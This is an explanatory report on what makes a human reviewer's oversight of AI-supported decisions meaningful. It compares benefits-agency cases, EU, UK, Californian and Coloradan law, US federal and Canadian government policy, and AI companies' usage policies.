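# Who counts as a responsible human reviewer of AI-supported decisions

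## What an AI-supported decision is and what the reviewer does

An AI-supported decision is one in which the output of an AI system, such as a score, ranking, recommendation or draft, contributes to the outcome. Many laws and policies require a human to review such decisions when they are about people. The reviewer is the person who checks the AI output in a particular case before the decision takes effect, or reconsiders the decision afterwards.

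Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to assess disability claims. A woman applies, describes the condition that keeps her from working and attaches a letter from her doctor. The system recommends refusing her claim. An official must approve or reject that recommendation, and her income depends on the official's decision.

### From the form to the appeal

Her claim passes through six stages: data, output, review, decision, notice and appeal. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions describes a fairly close real parallel in *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a public record from February 2025. Claimants type their medical conditions into a free text box. A language model matches the words to the department's list of recognised conditions, and an automated step registers the claim under the closest match. An agent then reviews the case and decides whether to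 award the benefit. A claimant who disagrees can appeal in the usual way.

This tool only codes the condition and recommends nothing, so it does much less than the system in the example. Still, a wrong code can mislead an agent. The first version, from 2020, matched words by their spelling and turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". It got 35% of conditions right. The language model that replaced it got 87% right on a test of 360 cases, which leaves about 47 people with the wrong condition recorded until an agent notices. DWP now reports a monthly average of 91.4%, although the same record lists a planned check of live matches as outstanding.

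People can take part at nearly every stage, but their involvement matters more at some stages than at others. At the data stage, the claimant fills in the form and staff may add records, but software can take over here too. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a tool called Automated Decision Support gathers veterans' records and summarises the medical evidence before an examiner decides. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, the VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, as its use of the tool grew. The VA denies that the tool causes errors, and the fact that errors rose as use grew does not prove that it does. The worry is still reasonable, because an examiner who works from a summary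 has little chance of noticing a record missing from it.

The software carries out the output stage. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count designing the system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before anyone decides a real case. Typing in the data does not count either.

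During review, the official reads the file and the recommendation. The official then decides by approving or rejecting, though in practice both stages may happen in a single click. The notice is the letter that then tells the woman the outcome and the reasons. Errors can enter at this stage too. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, the VA's inspector general reported in April 2026 that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely.

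In an appeal, someone new looks at the decision, but only after the organisation has applied it to the person. The ICO wants human involvement before that point, while someone can still change the decision. A successful appeal may give the woman her benefit, but it cannot supply the human involvement that was missing when the office refused her.

### Four roles

The official who handles the woman's claim is the reviewer. The reviewer sees one file and can change one outcome.

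A monitor sees thousands of files, or more likely a dashboard that summarises them. The monitor might notice that refusals have doubled for people with fatigue conditions and have the system retrained or switched off, but would not normally decide this woman's claim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of human oversight on this difference between monitoring a system and reviewing a single case. In its hospital example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient carries out real-time oversight, while a system designer who watches for drift, the decline of a model's accuracy over time, carries out systemic oversight. The paper adds compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by using patient reports to demand retraining. One person can have more than one of these roles, so the radiologist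 may also report a pattern of errors to the people who can fix the model.

An executive also answers for the system as a whole. For the medical matching tool, DWP names a deputy director as "senior responsible owner". An executive in that role decides whether the office should use the system and how much time reviewers get, but may never open a claimant's file.

The person who hears the appeal is independent of the office and judges whether the refusal was right. Some organisations first review their own decision, which the VA calls a higher-level review. KSL reported on Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine whom the VA refused compensation for most of his conditions. After a higher-level review, the VA told him it had made errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received payment for some of the rejected claims. Anyone who reconsiders a case like his is also a reviewer, at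 a later stage of the process.

An organisation can perform one role well and leave another unfilled. A benefits office might have excellent monitoring, a named executive and a fair appeals process, and still refuse a claim that nobody has read. Spot checks don't solve this because, as the ICO points out, they leave some decisions unchecked.

### Supporting a decision and making it

Organisations that use AI on claims usually insist that it makes no decisions. The VA told a congressional subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported. DWP gave a similar assurance about its trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for checking, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. American health insurers say that AI never denies care.

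Such statements can be accurate but incomplete. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that manages medical billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that no AI issues the denials. But the software approves the simple requests and sends the others to a clinician, so it determines which patients risk a denial. Being selected for review can itself be a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error.

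The difference between supporting a decision and making one is easy to blur. In a single answer about its matching tool, DWP writes that the tool does not make a decision, and a sentence later describes eligibility as a decision made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". This is probably loose drafting, since elsewhere in the record the agent makes the decision.

It is more useful to look at what the human does. In one ICO example, a clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before choosing to issue a warning. In another, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and nobody reviews the figure. The second is a solely automated decision, which in data protection law means one made without meaningful human involvement.

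An official's signature is not enough to make a decision AI-supported rather than solely automated. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) read an earlier European rule similarly, arguing that a decision may formally belong to a person and still be solely automated if it originates in a computer and nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes final. So the same official at the benefits office, using the same software, could produce an AI-supported decision one day and a solely automated one the next, depending on whether the official weighed the claim.

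### Why organisations want the review to count

The UK's special rules on automated decisions apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and there is no meaningful human involvement. Refusing a disability benefit clearly has legal effects, so whether the rules apply to a refusal depends mainly on whether the benefits official's review counts as meaningful involvement. If it does, the decision falls outside these rules, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also notes.

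That gives the benefits office a motive to say that the review counts. The motive used to be stronger, because until February 2026 UK law prohibited significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. It now mostly permits them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. But according to the ICO, such decisions are still restricted when they use health data, which are "special category" personal data. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest. A disability claim contains extensive health data, so the office would still gain a lot from a reviewer whose involvement takes the decision outside these rules.

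Proper review takes time, and offices buy these systems to save time. DWP credits its matching tool with saving 42,500 hours over more than 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes a case. If an official spent four extra minutes checking each match, that saving would disappear. An office that keeps a human reviewer saves the most time when that person works quickly, but there is also the most legal reason to distrust a quick review.

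Some organisations make solely automated decisions without trying to evade the rules. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* interprets this finding to mean that the employers did not realise they were making automated decisions.

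### What the reviewer needs, and how review fails

Authority is the reviewer's power, on paper and in practice, to change or reject the outcome. A reviewer has none if the software offers only an "approve" button, and not much if every rejection brings a call from a manager. Australia's disability insurance scheme may provide an example. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* relays a report in *The Guardian* about an internal briefing, which suggested that computers would generate support plans and that staff could not amend them. The agency has said that trained staff will always approve the plans. If both accounts are right, staff will approve plans they cannot change. However, the account of the briefing is second-hand, and the agency's statement did not mention AI.

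Subject-matter knowledge covers the field, such as how chronic fatigue affects a person over a working week and what the benefit rules require. System knowledge covers what the output means, what the system was built for and how it tends to go wrong. With the old matching tool, a doctor who saw "chronic renal failure" on the screen might start looking for kidney tests, while an agent who knew that the tool matched words by spelling would first go back and read what the claimant wrote.

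An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the AI output. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without considering whether they are right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Researchers have studied it at length in experiments. An official who rubber-stamps never opens the doctor's letter, while one with automation bias reads in it that the woman cannot stand for ten minutes but concludes that the system must have taken this into account.

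DWP lists a review that is "not meaningful" among the risks of its tool. Its remedy is to train agents not to simply accept the result, and to give them an on-screen task to check the medical code against the evidence. That is sensible, but a completed task doesn't prove that the agent checked the evidence. Heavy workloads and production targets also give reviewers a reason to agree with the tool. At the VA hearing, the Democratic representative Nikki Budzinski complained of the loss of 2,700 claims examiners and of managers who punish staff for missing production targets, according to FedScoop.

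### Doing the task, being accountable and being liable

The official carries out the review. Being accountable for the review means having to explain and justify how it went, and the executive may be accountable for thousands of reviews that other people carried out. Being liable means having a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Liability may well fall on the benefits office as an organisation, regardless of who approved the decision. Moral blame is also separate, because the office may owe the woman money even though everyone in it acted reasonably.

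British benefits law has long allowed an officer to be responsible for the operation of a computer that decides claims without looking at the claims themselves. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a benefits decision. When several people share responsibility, it can diffuse between them, as Gaube and colleagues found when they tried out their framework on a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. They also warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

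### A short history

The demand for a human in the decision is older than most of the technology. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to France, where a scandal over SAFARI, a planned government database of citizens, led to a data protection law in 1978. That law barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and barred courts from basing judgments on such profiles even in part. French legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Few countries followed until the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. While drafting it in 1992, the European Commission warned that officials might give too much weight to a machine's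 apparently objective result, a tendency now called automation bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept the right in Article 22. In 2014 the European Parliament had proposed covering profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which could have included many decisions with a human in them, but "predominantly" was dropped in the negotiations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than decisions. Its Article 14 requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, and an organisation still has this duty when an official takes the final decision.

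## How laws define the human whose review counts

Whether an official's review of a disability claim counts depends on which law applies and what role human review plays in it. Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California place extra duties on automated decisions, but those duties don't apply if a human is involved enough in the decision. The EU AI Act and California's SB 947 require organisations to provide a human reviewer. Colorado's SB 26-189 lets people ask for a human review after a bad outcome. Most of these laws require similar qualities in the reviewer, but the consequences of choosing someone who lacks them differ greatly.

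### Review that takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on human involvement, but it does not describe the human. It comes closest when it gives people a right to "human intervention" if an organisation makes a solely automated decision because it is necessary for a contract or because they consented. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions, with its own safeguards.

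The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, described the reviewer in guidelines it finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must come from someone with the "authority and competence" to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

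"Competence" is ambiguous in the phrase "authority and competence", because European lawyers use the word for both skill and legal power. The regulators seem to have meant skill, since legal power would only repeat "authority", and another passage in the guidelines, about people who ask for human intervention, uses "authority and capability" instead. They did not specify what the reviewer must be skilled in. The guidelines do not bind courts, although the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

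If a benefits office in an EU country let its official approve refusals without reading them, it would breach Article 22 unless one of the exceptions applied, most likely a law authorising automated benefit decisions.

The UK has since put meaningful involvement into statute. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new Articles. Article 22A requires anyone assessing whether a decision had "no meaningful human involvement" to consider how far it results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Article does not mention the reviewer's authority, training or knowledge. Article 22D allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore accept a less thorough review than the regulator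 would, or require a more thorough one.

For now the description of the reviewer comes from the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026. It has five criteria, under which the human should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
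- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects one person to have both influence over a decision and the authority to change it. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a medical adviser may influence a decision that only a manager can change, and the manager may no longer listen to the adviser.

The training criterion concerns understanding the system, so an official could meet it after a good course on the software while knowing very little about chronic fatigue or the benefit rules. The ICO does not treat its list as complete, so one could expect more of a reviewer in a medical case, but the ICO doesn't state this explicitly in its guidance.

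Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the human took part. The ICO also warns that profiling is often so complex that a reviewer would find the outcome hard to explain or challenge. An office that relies heavily on profiling will therefore find it harder to show that its officials were meaningfully involved. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and the ICO may have finalised it since.

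When the human involvement falls short, the organisation can usually go ahead, but it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For the disability claim, the tighter restrictions on health data would also apply.

The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an intelligence officer could have stepped in but never did, though the same inaction by a benefits official would not take it outside the rule. The police may skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as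 soon as reasonably practicable.

California describes the reviewer in binding regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology", which the state's privacy agency adopted in July 2025. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made them effective from 1 January 2026. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know what the output means and how to use it in deciding, must analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and must have the authority to act on that analysis, whether by making the decision or by changing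 it.

A business has to meet all three. Wilson (2025) explains in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* that if it misses one, the decision counts as made without human involvement and the tool falls under the rules. For significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, the business must then notify people before using the tool and carry out a risk assessment. People also gain the right to opt out and to access information about the tool's use. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

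Under one exception, a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision and further conditions are met. A business with no proper reviewer before the decision can therefore avoid the opt-out duty by providing one afterwards, but it must still give the notice and conduct the risk assessment.

An article in the National Law Review presents the three conditions as the "human involvement" exception, which lets an organisation avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Critics of the rules worried about this kind of avoidance. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects public comments and the agency's replies, records objections to a late change that narrowed the draft from technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions to technology that "substantially replaces" them. Some commenters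 said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring tools. Others wanted the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

The agency refused to add those words, replying that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. This is a sensible reading, since nobody can analyse a file in four seconds. But it appears in a reply to a comment on page 6 of a 141-page appendix, so a manager who reads only the regulation will not find it.

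Business groups, by contrast, feared that a reviewer could never get through all the "relevant" information and proposed "necessary" instead. They also suggested that reviewers should only need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, and should not have to review each result. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept its wording but assured them that the reviewer need not analyse "all" information. The European guidelines refer to all the relevant data, so a reviewer who reads half the file can more easily argue in California than in Europe that the review counts. The agency also removed a passage on evaluating the need for human involvement from its rules on risk assessments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

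Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* compares California's rules with the GDPR and the UK GDPR, which also focus on fully automated decisions. It finds California's rules narrower than the Colorado Privacy Act, which also covers some automated processing that humans have reviewed.

### Review as a duty

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used to assess eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants and score people for credit. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people.

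Responsibility for the human reviewer is split between two organisations. Article 14 mainly covers the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The system must help them remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it produces recommendations for human decisions.

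The deployer must then assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the text of the law. An official can override a recommendation only if the provider has built a way to reject it and the deployer lets the official use it.

The AI Act is the only one of the six laws that lists "support" among the reviewer's conditions, and California's agency rejected an explicit reference to time and resources. The Act does not define support, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. An office with two reviewers and 4,000 claims a week would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. It does not define "competence" either, though its preamble specifically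 mentions an adequate level of AI literacy, which suggests that competence involves knowledge of the system.

Article 14 also does not specify how often the human must look at individual cases. Oversight has to be effective and proportionate to the risk, and for some systems that might mean a person who watches the results and intervenes when something goes wrong. This could satisfy the AI Act while each decision remained solely automated under the GDPR, because nobody had weighed the individual case. An office in the EU has to comply with both laws, so it cannot assume that an overseer who satisfies one also satisfies the other.

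The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which removes many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm. Even then, under Article 26(10), police who run a face from recorded footage through a database may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output.

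None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, days before most would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. From then on, a deployer that assigns oversight to someone without authority or training will breach the Act, even if every decision that person approved was right.

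California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers a much smaller set of decisions, those to discipline or dismiss employees. Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct "a human" to corroborate the decision. The human can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations, the personnel file, work samples or witness interviews.

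The Act does not describe the reviewer further or require the reviewer to have any authority, training or knowledge, so an employer could give the job to a new personnel assistant. But the reviewer's conclusion has legal force. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it to make the decision. However, a manager could still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

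The verb "corroborate" is a poor choice for a safeguard against automation bias because, under it, reviewers look for support for the output, and they may look in the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's badge reader often fails to register people on their first attempt, and the system recommends dismissing a worker for lateness. A reviewer who opens the badge log will find late arrivals recorded there and can report that the data match. An interview with the worker's supervisor would probably reveal the fault, but the Act doesn't require one.

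An earlier, stronger draft required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" whenever the employer used the output to assist in a decision, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions also covered "deactivation" decisions and a broader class of workers. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a still broader bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to another article in the National Law Review.

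The word "primarily" may cause the most trouble in practice. The Act does not define it, as a longer account in the National Law Review notes, and an employer that claims the score was one factor among many may escape the duty to have a human corroborate it. But in an action over the review duty, once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the duty. An employer that did primarily rely on the system must also tell the employee in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

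SB 947 expressly sets its effective date as 1 July 2027, although most Californian bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing. GovBuddy's summary of the bill mentions a requirement for the worker's consent that is not in the statute.

Many large employers in California will have a reason to choose a better reviewer than SB 947 requires. Complying with SB 947 does not exempt them from the state's privacy rules, which include dismissals among significant decisions. A reviewer without authority could satisfy SB 947 but leave the employer's tool subject to those rules.

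### Review on request after a bad outcome

Colorado's legislature passed its new law in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader AI law from 2024 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a person ask for "meaningful human review" of an important decision about them if an automated system materially influenced it and the outcome was adverse. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Some insurers and health-care organisations are exempt. The system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or recommending a result.

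Colorado's law can cover a decision even if a human took part in making it. If a recruiter reads every application but starts from a tool's ranked list, the recruiter's own review could exempt the tool from California's privacy rules. In Colorado, a rejected applicant could still ask for a review if the ranking affected the result.

The definition of that review is the most detailed in any of these statutes. The company must designate a reviewer who is trained to conduct the review and has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence and have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. The company does not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets.

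The law doesn't define "primary evidence", but the term presumably means an original document, such as a doctor's letter, rather than the system's summary of it. The distinction would matter a lot where software has prepared the file.

Colorado also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". No other law in this group includes independence from the output in its definition of a proper review. The condition is good but hard to prove. If a reviewer agrees with the system in 98 of 100 cases, the agreement rate alone does not show whether the reviewer defaulted to the output or the system was right in those cases.

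The knowledge condition requires only that the reviewer have access to sufficient information about the system, so an unread manual in a shared folder might satisfy it. The training requirement probably closes some of this gap. Developers must also give companies a statement of the system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review, so a company will find it hard to claim it wasn't informed.

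People get the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not define this phrase either, and a company that rejects 20,000 applicants a year will surely argue that it cannot review every rejection. The legislature's official summary, written for an earlier version of the bill, omits this exception, so anyone who relies on the summary will think the right is stronger than it is. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 2027 and could narrow the exception. The law does not bar the original decision-maker from doing the review, and it does not suspend the decision during the review.

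A company must explain the right within 30 days of the adverse decision, but the person still has to act on the notice. If the company refuses a required review or assigns it to someone who lacks the necessary authority, the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

The GDPR and the UK GDPR also give people the right to obtain human intervention after a solely automated decision. The European guidelines require the reviewer to thoroughly assess all the relevant data and anything new that the individual has supplied. Article 22C of the UK GDPR refers only to human intervention "on the part of the controller". Someone at the organisation therefore has to intervene, but the Article does not require that person to have the power to change the decision.

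### Authority, knowledge and the differences that remain

Five of the six definitions include authority. The AI Act, the Californian privacy rules and the Colorado statute include it in the law itself. For the GDPR and the UK GDPR, it comes from regulators' guidance. A court could reject that guidance, and in the UK a minister could displace it with regulations. SB 947 omits authority, and its rule against using a discredited output only partly makes up for the omission.

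Knowledge of the system is nearly as common a requirement. The ICO's criterion covers the system's logic and limitations, California requires the reviewer to be able to interpret the output, and Article 14 of the AI Act gives a longer list. Only the word "competence", in the European guidelines and the AI Act, might extend to knowledge of the field in which the decision is made, such as medicine, benefits law or hiring, and neither text confirms this.

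Subject-matter knowledge is arguably implied. A reviewer has to consider the doctor's letter, and someone who cannot tell whether the letter supports the claim has hardly considered it. General laws cover every field from lending to school admissions, so their drafters could not list the expertise needed for each. Some laws on particular fields require a licensed professional. Still, an organisation that reads only the general laws will find clear instructions to train its reviewers on the software, but much less about whether they understand the cases.

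| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK GDPR, Article 22A | California privacy rules | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the human matters** | Before a significant decision, to keep it outside the rules; afterwards on request in some cases | Whenever a deployer uses a high-risk system | Before a significant decision, to keep it outside the rules; afterwards on request | Before a significant decision, to keep the tool outside the rules | On request, after an adverse outcome | When an employer primarily relies on an output to discipline or dismiss |
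| **Authority** | Yes, in regulators' guidelines | Yes | Yes, in the ICO's draft | Yes | Yes | No, but an adverse finding bars use of the output |
| **System knowledge** | Perhaps, as "competence" in the guidelines | Yes | Yes, in the ICO's draft | Yes | Training, and access to information about the system | No |
| **Subject-matter knowledge** | Perhaps, as "competence" in the guidelines | Perhaps, as "competence" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
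| **What the reviewer considers** | All relevant data, in the guidelines | The output and the system's operation | Relevant data and factors, in the ICO's draft | The output and other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence | Data behind the output, or other supporting information |
| **Time or support** | Not stated | "Necessary support" | Not stated | Only in the agency's replies to comments | Not stated | Not stated |
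| **If the test is failed** | Solely automated decision, unlawful without an exception | Breach of the deployer's duty | Solely automated decision, with safeguards and tighter limits for sensitive data | Notice, opt-out, access and risk-assessment duties | Breach, if the company owed a review | Breach, and no use of an output that the employer cannot corroborate |
| **Date** | Applies since May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Applies since February 2026; guidance still a draft in June 2026 | Effective January 2026; existing users must comply by January 2027 | January 2027 | July 2027 |

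## How organisations name the reviewer in their own policies

Suppose the benefits office's AI policy contains the sentence "a human will review AI outputs". An official couldn't tell from this sentence who should review a disability claim, whether that person may reject the recommendation or how long they have. The laws leave much of this for the office to decide. Other organisations choose the reviewer by rank or qualifications, or hold whoever submits the work responsible for it.

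Some organisations barely define the reviewer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November 2026, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, insurance, medicine and essential government services, so the rule would cover the refusal of a disability benefit. But OpenAI does not describe the reviewer, so a temporary clerk who can only approve decisions might count.

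OpenAI revised this rule in October 2026 but added nothing about the reviewer. The version in the November 2025 *Usage policies* covered high-stakes "decisions". The rule now also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to services. This is an improvement, because software can stop a payment without anyone calling it a decision.

OpenAI names a professional in only one place, a clause that bars customers from offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". "Involvement" could mean checking every answer or approving the tool once before launch. Either way, the clause would not help the woman with the disability claim, because the official handling her case is deciding a claim, not giving licensed advice.

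### Senior officials

Governments tend to specify rank first. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) requires every US federal agency to have a Chief AI Officer. In the largest agencies, the officer must be a senior executive or equivalent. Elsewhere, the officer must be at Grade 14 or above, near the top of the main federal pay scale. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

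The memorandum sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. AI used in this way to decide benefits claims counts as high-impact unless the agency documents why it should not. The Chief AI Officer can waive any of the safeguards, including human oversight, for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year.

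Before a high-impact system goes into use, an independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the system, examines the assessment of its likely effects and notes any concerns. Another official then reads those comments and signs to accept the risk. The independent reviewer has no veto, and neither person needs to look at individual claims.

The memorandum has much less on the official who handles an individual case. Agencies must train "operators" to interpret and act on the output of the specific system they use. They must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, "when appropriate", offer people a timely human review and an appeal. The Office of Management and Budget does not define "operator" or "suitable", and it does not require operators to know benefits law or to be able to reject an output. An agency that breaches these duties must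 stop using the AI, which is a severe penalty given how vague the duties are.

Canada also makes a senior official responsible, but the human's role depends on the stakes. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system's impact before the system goes into production. *Text changes to the Directive*, a November 2024 proposal from the Secretariat, would assign that duty to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another "senior official" named by the department's head. The older wording was apparently "any other person", so the proposal gives more weight to rank.

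The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). The system may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the department must also commission a peer review from level 2 upwards. The peer reviewers examine the system, not individual cases.

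Whether a person decides a claim in Canada therefore depends on how a department fills in a form. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they did not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for questions about risk, because a department that knows little about its system could end up with a lower level, and perhaps with no human decision at all.

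In the UK, an organisation can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions by showing that a human was meaningfully involved. Human involvement alone does not have this effect in Canada or the United States. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision. US agencies cannot avoid the high-impact label merely by adding human oversight. The VA insists that a trained employee decides every disability claim, but that alone would not exempt it from the memorandum. It could still argue that the AI output was not a principal basis for the decision.

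Choosing a reviewer by rank gives the public someone with the power to stop a bad system. It does little to help with an individual claim, because an assistant deputy minister will not read the claimant's letter from a doctor and probably could not judge it.

### People qualified in the field

AI companies sell to hospitals, banks and benefits offices alike, so they cannot specify a reviewer by job title. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November 2026, specifies qualifications instead. It applies to recommendations in eleven "high-risk areas", including medicine, credit, employment and public benefits. A "qualified person" must meaningfully review such a recommendation before anyone uses it to implement a decision or gives it to someone as advice. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, any licence the law requires for the work,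 and the authority to change the recommendation. They remain responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate.

Anthropic gives its reviewer both the power to refuse and a duty to answer, which few of these policies do. Unlike most of the general laws, it explicitly requires knowledge of the field, but it does not mention the system's common errors, so an official could qualify without knowing any of them.

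The definition has changed. An earlier Anthropic policy called for a "qualified professional in that field" and covered only content that a business provided to its consumers. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* confirmed that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. The new policy drops that limit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes to the high-risk requirements as clarifications, but they seem to extend the requirements to employers that use the model internally to rank applicants.

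Replacing "professional" with "person" makes sense for benefits, where the official who decides usually holds no professional licence. It also weakens the requirement, because training or experience is enough and the office itself judges whether its official has either. Anthropic can require that the official have authority, but only the office can grant it. If the office doesn't, Anthropic can warn it or cut off its access to the model, but neither step helps a claimant the office has already refused. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it considers their safeguards adequate.

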